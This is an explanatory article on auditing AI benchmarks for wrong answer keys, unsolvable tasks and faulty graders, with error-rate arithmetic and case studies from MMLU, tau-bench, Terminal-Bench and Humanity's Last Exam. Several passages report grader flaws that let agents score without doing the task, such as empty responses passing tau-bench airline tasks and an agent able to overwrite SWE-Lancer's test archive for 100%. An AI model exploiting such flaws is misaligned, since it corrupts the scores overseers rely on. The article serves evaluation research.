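# Auditing AI benchmarks for wrong answer keys and unsolvable tasks

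## What broken test items do to a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, companies use them to choose a product, and safety teams use some of them to judge whether a model has a dangerous skill. Each question or task, together with whatever grades it, is an item. The model attempts every item, a grader marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and the score is the percentage of passes. The grader is almost always a program, because a benchmark may have thousands of items and every new model has to attempt them all.

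For a question with a short answer, the grader compares the model's answer with the answer key, which the benchmark's makers wrote in advance. A coding task has no single right answer, so the grader runs hidden tests, which the model can't see, to check whether its code behaves correctly. If the task is to take an action, such as changing a booking in a simulated airline, the grader compares the final database with the one the makers expected. Sometimes another language model judges the result, which adds noise to the score. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) evaluated one unchanged setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%.

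All of this assumes the items are sound. If the key is wrong, the grader will fail every model that answers correctly, on every run, and the final percentage will not show the error. A broken item is one whose grade does not show whether the model did what the task asked. Auditing a benchmark means checking its items for broken ones. Auditors have found them in many well-known benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and SWE-bench (real programming tasks).

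### Kinds of broken item

The simplest fault is a wrong answer key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a set of school arithmetic problems. The problem states that you had 14 bags of cookies, adds some irrelevant totals, and asks how many bags you have. The key lists the answer as 2 when it should be 14.

In other items, the question is flawed. Vendrow and colleagues found a word problem that mentions ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second, and a question about a curve whose defining equations were missing. Ambiguity is harder to spot because the question reads normally. τ-bench tests AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions) on simulated customer service. *SABER* (2025), which re-audited the benchmark, describes a customer who asks to pay "with the credit card" but has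 several cards on file.

A question can also have several valid answers when the key allows only one. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was for years the standard test of a language model's knowledge. In one logic question, the key accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same thing.

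In coding and agent tasks, the same problem appears as tests that are too strict. One task in Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a computer's command line, was to speed up a database query. The tests failed any agent that changed the database file at all, but the instructions didn't mention this rule. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, fixed the task by stating the rule. They also found faulty software environments, with memory limits so low that even the makers' own solution hit them. Environments can also break after release. OSWorld has agents operate ordinary desktop programs, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section broke because live websites changed their layout or addresses. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, estimate that this lowered a leading agent's score in that section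 by 28 percentage points.

Most of these faults lower scores, but tests that are too weak raise them. In one task from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, the agent must tell each manager what some equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) gave the grader replies with the right totals but reversed budget verdicts, and the replies got full marks. Wrong keys can also raise a score if a model happens to make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

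### The arithmetic

Let *r* be the error rate, the share of a benchmark's items that are broken. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on the sound items and *b* its pass rate on the broken ones. Out of *N* items, (1 − *r*)*N* are sound and the model passes a fraction *a* of them; *rN* are broken and it passes a fraction *b* of those. Adding the passes and dividing by *N* gives the score:

*s* = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*

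The score mixes *a*, the only part worth knowing, with *b*, which may reflect luck, a shared mistake, or contamination (the presence of the items or their solutions in the model's training data).

Suppose every broken item rejects correct work, so that *b* = 0. A perfect model then scores 1 − *r*, which is the highest score possible through correct work. If 15% of items are broken, that maximum is 85%.

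If two models have the same *b*, the *rb* terms cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so the difference between the models shrinks by the same factor. At *r* = 15%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5, and the models stay in the same order. If *b* differs, the order can change. At the same *r*, a model that is 2 points better on the sound items gains only 1.7 points from them, while a rival whose pass rate on the broken items is 12 points higher gains 1.8 points and scores higher overall.

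When a model scores near the top of a benchmark, broken items can cause most of its failures. Suppose a model scores 95% on a benchmark where 4% of the items are broken and the grader marks all of those wrong. Out of 100 items it fails five, and four of those five (80%) are broken. Its accuracy on the sound items is 95 out of 96, or about 99%. When models scored 60%, the same four items made up only a tenth of the failures, so few people had reason to look at them.

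Models had levelled off at 90 to 95% on older benchmarks, and people commonly blamed bad questions for the remaining errors. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up samples from fifteen such benchmarks and found that label noise accounted for more than half of the models' failures on most of them. But the noise had also obscured real failures. On most of the cleaned sets, no model of early 2025 got everything right, and several leading models failed a question about somebody who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it" got full of ink.

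Calculating *a* from a published score requires *b*, which can't be worked out from the score alone. If a model scores 70% and 15% of the items are broken, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 65% (if it passed all the broken ones) to 82% (if it passed none). An error rate is therefore not enough to correct a score, and somebody has to fix the items and mark the answers again.

### What happened when people fixed the items

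Early evidence about rankings was fairly reassuring. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example that the team sent for checking. The team estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, with rates ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a huge collection of doodles. These are lower bounds because nobody had checked the examples the algorithm didn't flag. When experts checked a random sample of the unflagged images in ImageNet, the best-known of the ten, its estimated error rate rose from 6% to nearly 20%.

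Correcting the errors the crowd workers had confirmed left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models essentially unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, however, the model that ranked first against the original labels fell to 29th against the corrected ones, and the model that ranked last rose to first. The larger models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes, which in the terms above is a high *b*. ImageNet had too few such images for this to affect the overall ranking much, but Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if correctable errors had made up 9% of the test set instead of 3%, a small model would have overtaken a larger one from the same family.

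For MMLU, 14 experts re-marked 100 random questions in each subject, and Gema and colleagues estimated an error rate of 6.49% for the whole exam. In virology, however, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, many of them easy questions with the wrong letter in the key. When only the sound virology questions counted, Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 57% to 93%, and it moved from eighth to a tie for first among the ten models compared. It had ranked 16th in virology on a longer leaderboard, but comparing that rank with its tie for first would slightly overstate the effect. Putting the virology error rate and the two scores into the formula gives a *b* of roughly 30%, close to what blind guessing among four options would earn.

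The audits of 2026 found higher error rates and larger changes in scores. In text-to-SQL benchmarks, a model turns an English question into a database query, and the grader compares the query's result with that of a reference query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) found faults in 263 of the 498 items in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items with public reference queries (62.8%). The mistakes are mundane. For example, one query swaps longitude and latitude, and another treats "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, so its count wrongly includes kindergarten children.

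They then drew 100 items at random from the larger BIRD set, corrected the 48 that needed it, and reran 16 systems. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%. One system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while another improved slightly but fell from fourth to thirteenth because other systems improved more. The old and new rankings correlated at only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. Each item is worth one percentage point in a set of 100, so the exact places are not very reliable. The small sample is less likely to explain the weak correlation, because the ranking on the same 100 items before correction correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full set.

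Repairing Terminal-Bench, by contrast, changed its ranking little. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. The repairs shifted scores by up to 12 points, but none of the 19 agents moved more than three places, and the correlation between results before and after was 0.958. This is probably because the defects had lowered the capable agents' scores about equally. Nearly two thirds of the change in pass rates on the repaired tasks came from five tasks that agents had passed at most 15% of the time, so *b* in the formula was close to zero on those tasks for almost every agent. In the BIRD sample, the corrections turned an average of 16 fails into passes and 8 passes into fails per system, but these numbers varied considerably between systems. A high error rate reorders a ranking only when the broken items favour some models over others.

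An error in one line of code can distort a benchmark score. Xiao and Cai audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules, such as tax law, to particular cases. The grader for one set of 96 tax questions deleted decimal points before reading the number, so an answer of $259,487.13 became nearly $26 million and failed against a key of $259,487. Fixing this and a formula that could never accept a zero raised three models from 8 or 9 passes to between 87 and 91 on the same answers. In a second tax benchmark, the program that generated the keys did not apply an instruction to enter zero when a subtotal was negative. Applying it changed 27 of 300 keys and cut one model's lead over another from 14 cases to 4. Xiao and Cai chose their benchmarks and many of their cases deliberately, so these figures measure particular faults and should not be read as error rates for benchmarks of this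 type.

### Scores that were too high

τ-bench gives undeserved credit on some of its airline tasks. The customer in these tasks asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to look up the rules and refuse. The grader checks that the database has not changed, so an agent that sends back empty responses also passes. Zhu and colleagues built such an agent, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent running on GPT-4o. In the formula, the empty-response agent has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, with *r* = 38%.

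Their paper turns such cases into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of checks for people who build or use agent benchmarks. The first condition behind it is that a task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the skill being tested. The second is that the grader should report a pass if and only if the agent has solved the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven failed the first condition and seven failed the second. In KernelBench, where models write code for graphics chips, the tests varied the input values but not the shape of the data, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite, allowing it to score 100% without solving any tasks.

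The same 50 airline tasks in τ-bench have other kinds of faults. Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for agents, lists known problems in 24 of them in the airline entry of its *Benchmark* pages and offers a cleaned version with the remaining 26. Some of the discarded answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids it to cancel. Empty responses have also been a problem in a newer benchmark, WildClawBench. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports that a flaw in its grading gave an empty submission full marks.

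A grader can inflate a model's score by dropping questions. The official scoring program for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, leaves out any question for which it finds no prediction. In Xiao and Cai's tests, one model failed to produce a usable answer for 53 of 285 questions and scored 58% on the rest. When the missing answers were counted as zero, its score fell to 47%, 11 points behind a model that had scored about the same before.

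### Why the direction matters for safety

A ten-point error in either direction is a nuisance when you are choosing a coding assistant, but in safety work the direction matters a great deal. Developers and governments test models for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers, and a low score on those tests is reassuring. Suppose a developer has promised extra security for any model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks. If 30% of the tasks are impossible as written, a model that can solve 80% of the rest scores 56% and does not trigger the extra security. Other problems can also make scores too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found they had been underestimating models on a cybersecurity evaluation because the models sometimes refused to continue the task.

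Such tests can also overstate the danger. CVE-Bench measures whether agents can exploit real flaws in websites. For one kind of attack, its grader checked only that a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command had not run. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated the agents' measured success by 32.5 points. An error like this could lead to needless restrictions, but it would not leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

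A guard model checks what an agent is about to do and blocks it if it breaks the rules, and a company may deploy the agent because the guard scored well on a benchmark. In the test set of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for such guards, Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of records in which the guard's input is identical but the answer key labels it a violation in one place and acceptable in another. These groups contain 143 of the 11,545 records, too few to change the score much. How the items are counted can matter more than a few wrong keys. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that one guard's score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, dropped from 0.902 to 0.719 when every interaction carried equal weight. The paper does not call the benchmarks broken, but anyone deciding whether to rely on that guard would want to see both scores.

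## How to find the items worth checking

Checking an item takes an expert's time, so auditors usually check only some of a benchmark's items, and how they choose those items limits what they can conclude. In a random audit, they pick items at random, and the share that is broken estimates the error rate of the whole benchmark. In a targeted audit, they check the items that look suspect. This finds more broken items per hour, but the share of broken items among the suspects can be many times the benchmark's overall rate.

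### Random and targeted audits

If a share *p* of *n* randomly drawn items is broken, the 95% interval for the whole benchmark is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If 15% of the items in a sample of 300 are broken, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the true error rate is probably between 11% and 19%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The formula is useless when the auditors find no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. But if 3% of a benchmark's items were broken, the chance of drawing 100 sound ones would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A sample of 100 with no errors is therefore still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

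Both calculations assume that the auditors fixed the sample size in advance. If they keep checking until the estimate looks precise enough, they need a method that stays valid whenever they stop. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) tested several methods for estimating the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, using 33,403 species labels from a wildlife project in Kenya. An existing method that allows early stopping needed a median of 4,021 expert reviews, and theirs needed 603. The simple interval above would have needed 1,481, but it relies on an approximation and doesn't allow early stopping.

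One method saves work by sending experts mostly to the groups of records with the most uncertain labels, then weighting each result to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 100 look suspect, and the auditors check 50 suspects and 50 of the others. They find 30 broken items among the suspects and 2 among the rest. The raw rate of 32% is far too high because suspects make up half the sample but only a tenth of the benchmark. Each checked suspect represents 2 items and each other checked item represents 18, so the estimated number of broken items is 30 × 2 + 2 × 18 = 96, or 9.6%.

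The weighting works only if every item had some chance of being picked. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one of their models got wrong. They note that this gives only a lower bound on the number of faulty questions, since the models may all agree with a wrong key. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, later had an expert review one of the same benchmarks, GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems. The expert found 16 more faulty questions, but this audit also counted faults in the grading program, which the earlier one had left out.

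### Items that every model fails

The obvious items to check are those that no model gets right. Some are just hard, but items with wrong answer keys also end up in this group. OpenAI used the same reasoning when it audited coding tasks that its model kept failing.

The same thing happens by accident when benchmark makers use a failure screen, a rule that keeps only the items that chosen models get wrong. They do this to make a benchmark hard, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how many wrong labels such screens let through. The test bed was the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which people have relabelled twice, so the wrong labels are largely known. The result follows from a simple relation:

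*θ* = *πc*/*f*

Here *π* is the share of all images that are mislabelled, *c* is the share of mislabelled images that survive the screen, and *f* is the share of all images that survive it. Dividing the mislabelled survivors (*πc*) by all survivors (*f*) gives *θ*, the share of survivors that are mislabelled.

In ImageNet, 11.1% of the labels are wrong. Keeping only the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong leaves 3.8% of the images, and 61% of those are mislabelled. The screen therefore keeps about 21% of the mislabelled images (*c* = 0.61 × 0.038/0.111) and about 1.7% of the correctly labelled ones (0.39 × 0.038/0.889), which makes it roughly twelve times as likely to keep a mislabelled image as a correctly labelled one.

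A looser screen flags images with a lower rate of label errors. A single standard classifier gets a quarter of the set wrong, and 28% of those images have a wrong label. Each time a stricter screen halves the share of images flagged, the error rate among them rises by a factor of about 1.4. Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what the maker of a hard benchmark wants.

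ImageNet-A is an exception. Its makers also kept images that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out the clear pictures of single objects. Guo had one annotator check 200 of these images without seeing any model's answer. Of the 140 that the annotator could decide, 10% had a wrong label, no worse than ImageNet as a whole. The human selection probably helped, although the classifier was also restricted, unusually, to 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Curation worked less well for ImageNet-Hard. Its makers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, but Guo still found that 32% of the images it took from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

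All of this evidence comes from images, and the evidence for text is much more limited. The closest example in Guo's paper is VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs with ten human answers each. Fewer than half of the annotators gave the official answer on 19% of all questions, compared with 66% of the questions that all six models failed. This measures disagreement between annotators, which is weaker evidence than a confirmed error. *Stands to Reason* (2025), a study of how well models recognise idioms, reports that many "errors" of the larger models were cases where the annotators found the label wrong or ambiguous. The paper warns that this doesn't mean a large part of the datasets is wrong, because an accurate model has few other failures, so even a small number of bad labels can make up a large share of its apparent errors.

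Land and Bikel (2026) ran a small direct test in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Among 20,986 text items, they found 27 that all 108 generative models they ran got wrong. They read all 27 and judged 22 to be mislabelled and 5 to be matters of taste. But these items all involve choosing the best of several replies, and in many of them the supposedly better reply was a single sentence while the rejected one did the task. The same proportion may not hold for hard science questions. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports hand checks of three suspect questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. There was independent evidence that the first had a wrong key, the second was ambiguous, and the third only listed a wrong option twice.

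### Item response theory

On a sound item, stronger models should do better than weaker ones. If they do worse, the key may be wrong. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, can find such items by using the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. Looking only for items that every model fails misses many faulty ones, because a single lucky guess is enough to rule an item out of the search.

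The theory describes each item by a curve:

chance of matching the key = *low* + (*high* − *low*) × *S*(*slope* × (*ability* − *difficulty*))

*S* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A very weak model matches the key with probability *low*, perhaps by guessing, and a very strong model matches it with probability *high*. On a sound item, *high* should be close to 1, however difficult the item is.

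Land and Bikel begin with a table showing whether each of 114 models matched the key on each item. They drop the items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, and a few ties, which leaves 19,164 items. Next they estimate each model's ability, using only items on which the better models tend to do better, so that bad keys don't distort the scale. Then they hold the abilities fixed and fit each item's curve twice, once with *high* set to 1 and once with *high* set to 0. In the second version, the chance of matching the key falls as ability rises. If the second curve fits the answers better, they flag the item and rank it for review by the size of the difference.

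One item they caught is about how many apples Marin and Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The correct answer, 240, isn't among the options, and the answer in the key is 150. The mistake came from GSM8K, and whoever converted the problem to multiple choice copied it.

The method flagged 874 items, of which 81%, or about 700, were mislabelled or subjective. So were 3% of the 18,290 unflagged items, or about 550. The method therefore finds only a little over half of the bad items.

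These percentages also depend on GPT-5.4, which read the arguments for and against each key and judged whether it was wrong. Land and Bikel checked the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 caught many faults but sometimes judged a key correct when they would have called it subjective. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it barely changed the ranking, but most of the models could still share a mistake.

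The method can't distinguish a wrong key from a correct key on a question with a very tempting wrong option. It flagged 6 of the 165 questions from GPQA Diamond. On those six, weak models seem to guess at random while strong ones choose the same wrong option. Land and Bikel counted these as false alarms because they assumed all GPQA keys were correct, so one or two could be real errors.

The curve method also needs many models. With the full panel, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled, leaving out the subjective ones. That fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with 7. Counting how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key gave 89% with the full panel. With 7 models, a simple count did slightly better than the curves, so an auditor with results from only a few models may as well use the count.

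Expert review supports this general approach. Truong and colleagues used a simpler statistic, which flags an item when models that get it right tend to get other items wrong. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspect questions in each of nine benchmarks, and in the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those questions had real flaws. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, since models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes.

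### Language models as reviewers

Flagged items still need review, and a language model can do this well when the faults are simple. When Truong and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to review the first 100 questions of GSM8K, 98% of the questions it called invalid were invalid. But nearly all of the faults were in the grading, such as a program that accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", and these are much easier to spot than it is to decide whether an expert's answer is right.

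*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) audits labels that call for more judgement. HH-RLHF is a collection of conversations in which a person has marked the better of two replies, and its test split contains 8,552 pairs. To find labels that might be wrong, the team showed a model similar labelled conversations and measured how much each one changed the probability the model gave to the human's choice. They flagged the 450 pairs with the most unusual results, then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each one with the similar pair that contradicted it most and judge whether either label was wrong. In one case, a user who had been drinking asked about driving home, and the human label favoured a reply that suggested trying to drive as a test.

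Gemini judged the label wrong in 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of random ones. The flags help, but no person confirmed these errors. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same flagged pairs, all three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of them. The audit's error count is 191 by Gemini's verdicts alone, 118 if at least two models must agree, and 38 if all three must.

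Song and colleagues attribute this mainly to strictness, since the three models reported errors in 38%, 35% and 25% of the cases, but strictness can't explain all of it. If the models differed only in strictness, the stricter ones would also report every error that a more lenient one did, and all three would agree on about 87% of cases. If each model reported errors at random at its own rate, they would agree on about 33%. They actually agreed on 48%, which is closer to the random figure, so a single model's verdict is weak evidence about any particular label.

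A judge's accuracy on one set of items also does not carry over to another. Guo counted an image as mislabelled only when two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both flagged it. On ImageNet images that had passed a failure screen, this method found 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. On ImageNet-A, it found only 1 of the 14 wrong labels that the human annotator had found.

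### When the audit itself is faulty

A bug in audit software can produce a convincing but wrong result. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five kinds of failure they ran into while auditing safety benchmarks. They edited the benchmark questions rather than checking the answer keys, and tested whether scores changed when the meaning changed and stayed the same when only the wording did.

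The first failure was that some edits never reached the model. The code changed the labels of the answer options, but the scoring program built its own version of the question without the change, so on two benchmarks every question edited this way was identical to the original. The second was that the program that extracted answers could read only 44% of one model's replies and counted the rest as wrong. The third was scoring that didn't follow the benchmark's own rules, and the team introduced one such bug while fixing the first problem. The fourth was treating the original and edited versions of a question as unrelated in the statistical analysis, which made the results look less certain than they were. The fifth was misinterpreting the results of a test of social bias. A fair model shouldn't react when the question swaps one group for another, but the audit's formula treated the lack of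 a reaction as a bad sign.

None of these faults would have been visible in the final numbers. The study proposes six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of its own ten results could have passed all six, because two of the checks had not yet been implemented. The study covers only two models and five benchmarks, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

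Auditors of answer keys can check an annotator's accuracy by planting items whose labels they already know to be right or wrong. Guo mixed 30 such images into the annotator's work. The annotator never called a correct label wrong, but accepted 4 of the 14 planted wrong labels that they were able to judge.

### Combining reviewers' votes

Reviewers make mistakes, so auditors often ask several people to check each item and then need a rule for combining their votes. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of sound items and catch 70% of broken ones, and their mistakes are independent. If one flag is enough to discard an item, a sound item survives only when all three reviewers pass it, which happens 73% of the time (0.9³). The rule therefore discards 27% of sound items. It catches 97% of broken items, because all three reviewers miss a broken item only 3% of the time (0.3³).

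Under a majority vote, at least two of the three reviewers have to flag an item. The probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or about 3%, for a sound item and 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or about 78%, for a broken one. The last column of the table assumes that 15% of the items reviewed are broken.

| Discard an item if | Sound items discarded | Broken items caught | Broken share of what remains |
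|---|---|---|---|
| any reviewer flags it | 27% | 97% | 0.6% |
| at least two flag it | 3% | 78% | 3.8% |
| all three flag it | 0.1% | 34% | 10.4% |

The first rule suits a team that wants a clean set and has items to spare, but it is a bad way to measure an error rate. In this example, at least one reviewer would flag 38% of the items, two and a half times the share that is broken. A majority vote would flag 14%, which is close to the true share only because it wrongly flags nearly as many sound items as it misses broken ones.

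If the auditors know how often a rule errs, they can correct for it:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the "any flag" rule this gives (0.376 − 0.271)/(0.973 − 0.271), which is again 15%. Real reviewers are less independent than this calculation assumes, because people with the same training, or models with similar training data, tend to misread the same question. Three votes are then less reliable than the table suggests, and most of the reviewers can confidently make the same mistake.

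The correction also requires a good estimate of how often reviewers make mistakes. In the part of ImageNet-Hard that didn't come from ImageNet, Guo's annotator judged 41% of the decidable labels wrong. The annotator had also missed some wrong labels among the controls, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 57%. But the controls included only 14 wrong labels, so the interval ran from 40% to 90%.

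## Checking answer keys: Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, published Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, with about two fifths in mathematics. The best models of the time scored below 10%. Several teams have since checked its answer keys and reported error rates from about 15% to nearly 30%. The rates differ in large part because the teams checked different questions and counted different things as errors.

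### Where errors could enter

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they made the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. They submitted an answer and an explanation of the solution with each question. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could be a co-author of the paper.

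Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it, and the system rejected questions that the models answered correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded these questions and helped to improve them, which left about 6,000 candidates. Organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set from those, published 2,500 questions and kept others private.

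The screen kept questions that the models failed, so it favoured questions with wrong answer keys. About 19% of attempts produced a question that passed. If 3% of the attempted questions had a wrong key and all of those passed, wrong keys would make up 16% of the questions sent to reviewers (0.03/0.186). The real figure could be quite different, because a contributor might have tried several versions of the same question. The prizes also gave contributors a reason to keep adjusting a question until the models failed, and they could do that by making it ambiguous, even by accident.

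The reviewers were supposed to catch such mistakes, but they did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Few people can check a research-level proof in that time, so for many questions the reviewers were judging whether the explanation looked plausible. After the release, the organisers ran a bug bounty, which invited the public to report errors.

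### Different rates for similar questions

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when judged against published literature (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, and released a smaller set of vetted questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

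The exam's makers did their own audits and reported how often experts disputed the answer key.

| Audit | Questions | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, as The Decoder reported it | chemistry and biology | answer conflicts with published literature or is misleading | about 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | estimate for the whole public exam | experts dispute the answer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | biology, chemistry and health subset | experts dispute the answer after review by several people | about 18% |
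| Phan and colleagues | the same subset | at least one reviewer disputes the answer | 25% |

The makers' three figures measure how often experts disagreed with the answer key. The share of wrong keys could be higher or lower, because several experts can accept a wrong answer and an expert can dispute a correct one. Counting every question that even one expert disputed raises the rate on the health and science subset from 18% to 25%, closer to FutureHouse's 29%.

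Phan and colleagues argue that one reviewer isn't enough for questions this specialised, and that a question's author should be able to answer objections. They add that some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience, so a literature search can't confirm the answer.

Using several reviewers reduces false alarms. Hearing from a question's author has benefits and risks, because the author may know something the reviewers don't but may also have a prize and a co-authorship to defend. Unpublished experience can explain why nobody finds a paper that supports an answer, but it is a weaker defence when published papers contradict the answer. Relying on it is also hard to reconcile with how *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes every solution, as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

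FutureHouse's rate shouldn't be applied to the whole exam. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the questions, so if 29% of those were broken, they would be only about 5% of the exam. The overall rate depends mostly on mathematics and the other subjects, which FutureHouse's figure doesn't cover.

### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check so far and covers all 2,500 items. The team works at the Chinese technology company Alibaba and includes members of its Qwen group, which builds language models.

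In the first stage, the team looked for items that were usable without changes. Outside experts judged the question, the answer key and the explanation separately. Several models also attempted each question up to eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. In-house experts then weighed the evidence. The team kept only the 668 items for which it had positive reasons to believe that both the question and the key were sound.

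In the second stage, two independent groups of experts proposed repairs for the items that looked fixable. Models sometimes generated further versions, and the in-house experts chose among the proposals or combined them. A repair could not change what the question tested. This stage produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remained uncertain, and the team labelled each with the reason for the doubt and the kind of expert who might resolve it.

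The revised and uncertain items total 1,832, or 73% of the exam, but not all of them had wrong answers. Many revisions changed only the explanation, which plays no part in grading, and an uncertain item may be sound. Among the mathematics items that the team didn't keep in the first stage, 66% had a faulty explanation but only 37% had a wrong answer.

In biology and medicine, 38% of the items that failed the first stage had a wrong answer. If 73% of the items in that field failed the first stage, as in the exam as a whole, about 28% of the field's answers were wrong (0.73 × 0.38), close to FutureHouse's figure. The same calculation gives about 27% for mathematics. Both estimates are rough because the failure rate may differ a good deal between subjects.

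Some of the corrections are easy to accept. The answer to one mathematics item was a general formula that failed when the team worked out small cases. A medical item described a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. Its key placed the damage in the reticular formation instead of the midbrain, where the nerve has its nucleus.

Another correction is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes the next pieces of text and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was what share of proposals to expect the target to accept if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips can run the two steps with slightly different arithmetic. The team changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory because the two models assign identical probabilities. An engineer who has tried this might well prefer the original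 answer. The exam's makers say they wanted to include this kind of practical knowledge, but a reviewer working from theory would mark it as a mistake.

### What the revisions did to scores

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. Scores rose by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points on the full set, and by 30 to 40 points on the items where they had changed the question or the answer key.

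These two gains reveal how many items had a revision that affects scoring, which the 1,143 figure doesn't. Let *w* be the share of such items. If scores on the other items stay the same, then

gain on the full set = *w* × gain on the revised items

GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full set and 38.04 on the revised items, so the revised items' share of the full set, *w*, is 9.95/38.04, or 26%. The same calculation gives between 25.9% and 26.2% for five of the seven models in the table. If the rate is similar for questions with images, about 650 of the 2,500 items had a change to the question or the key, and roughly 500 of the 1,143 revisions affected only the explanation.

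An error rate based on this 26% would still need adjusting in both directions. Some question changes only repaired notation, and models may have understood the originals well enough. But some of the 689 uncertain items are probably broken too.

With *w* = 26%, we can calculate each model's score on the items whose question and key stayed the same.

| Model | Question and key unchanged (calculated) | Revised items, before | Revised items, after |
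|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 24% | 8% | 43% |

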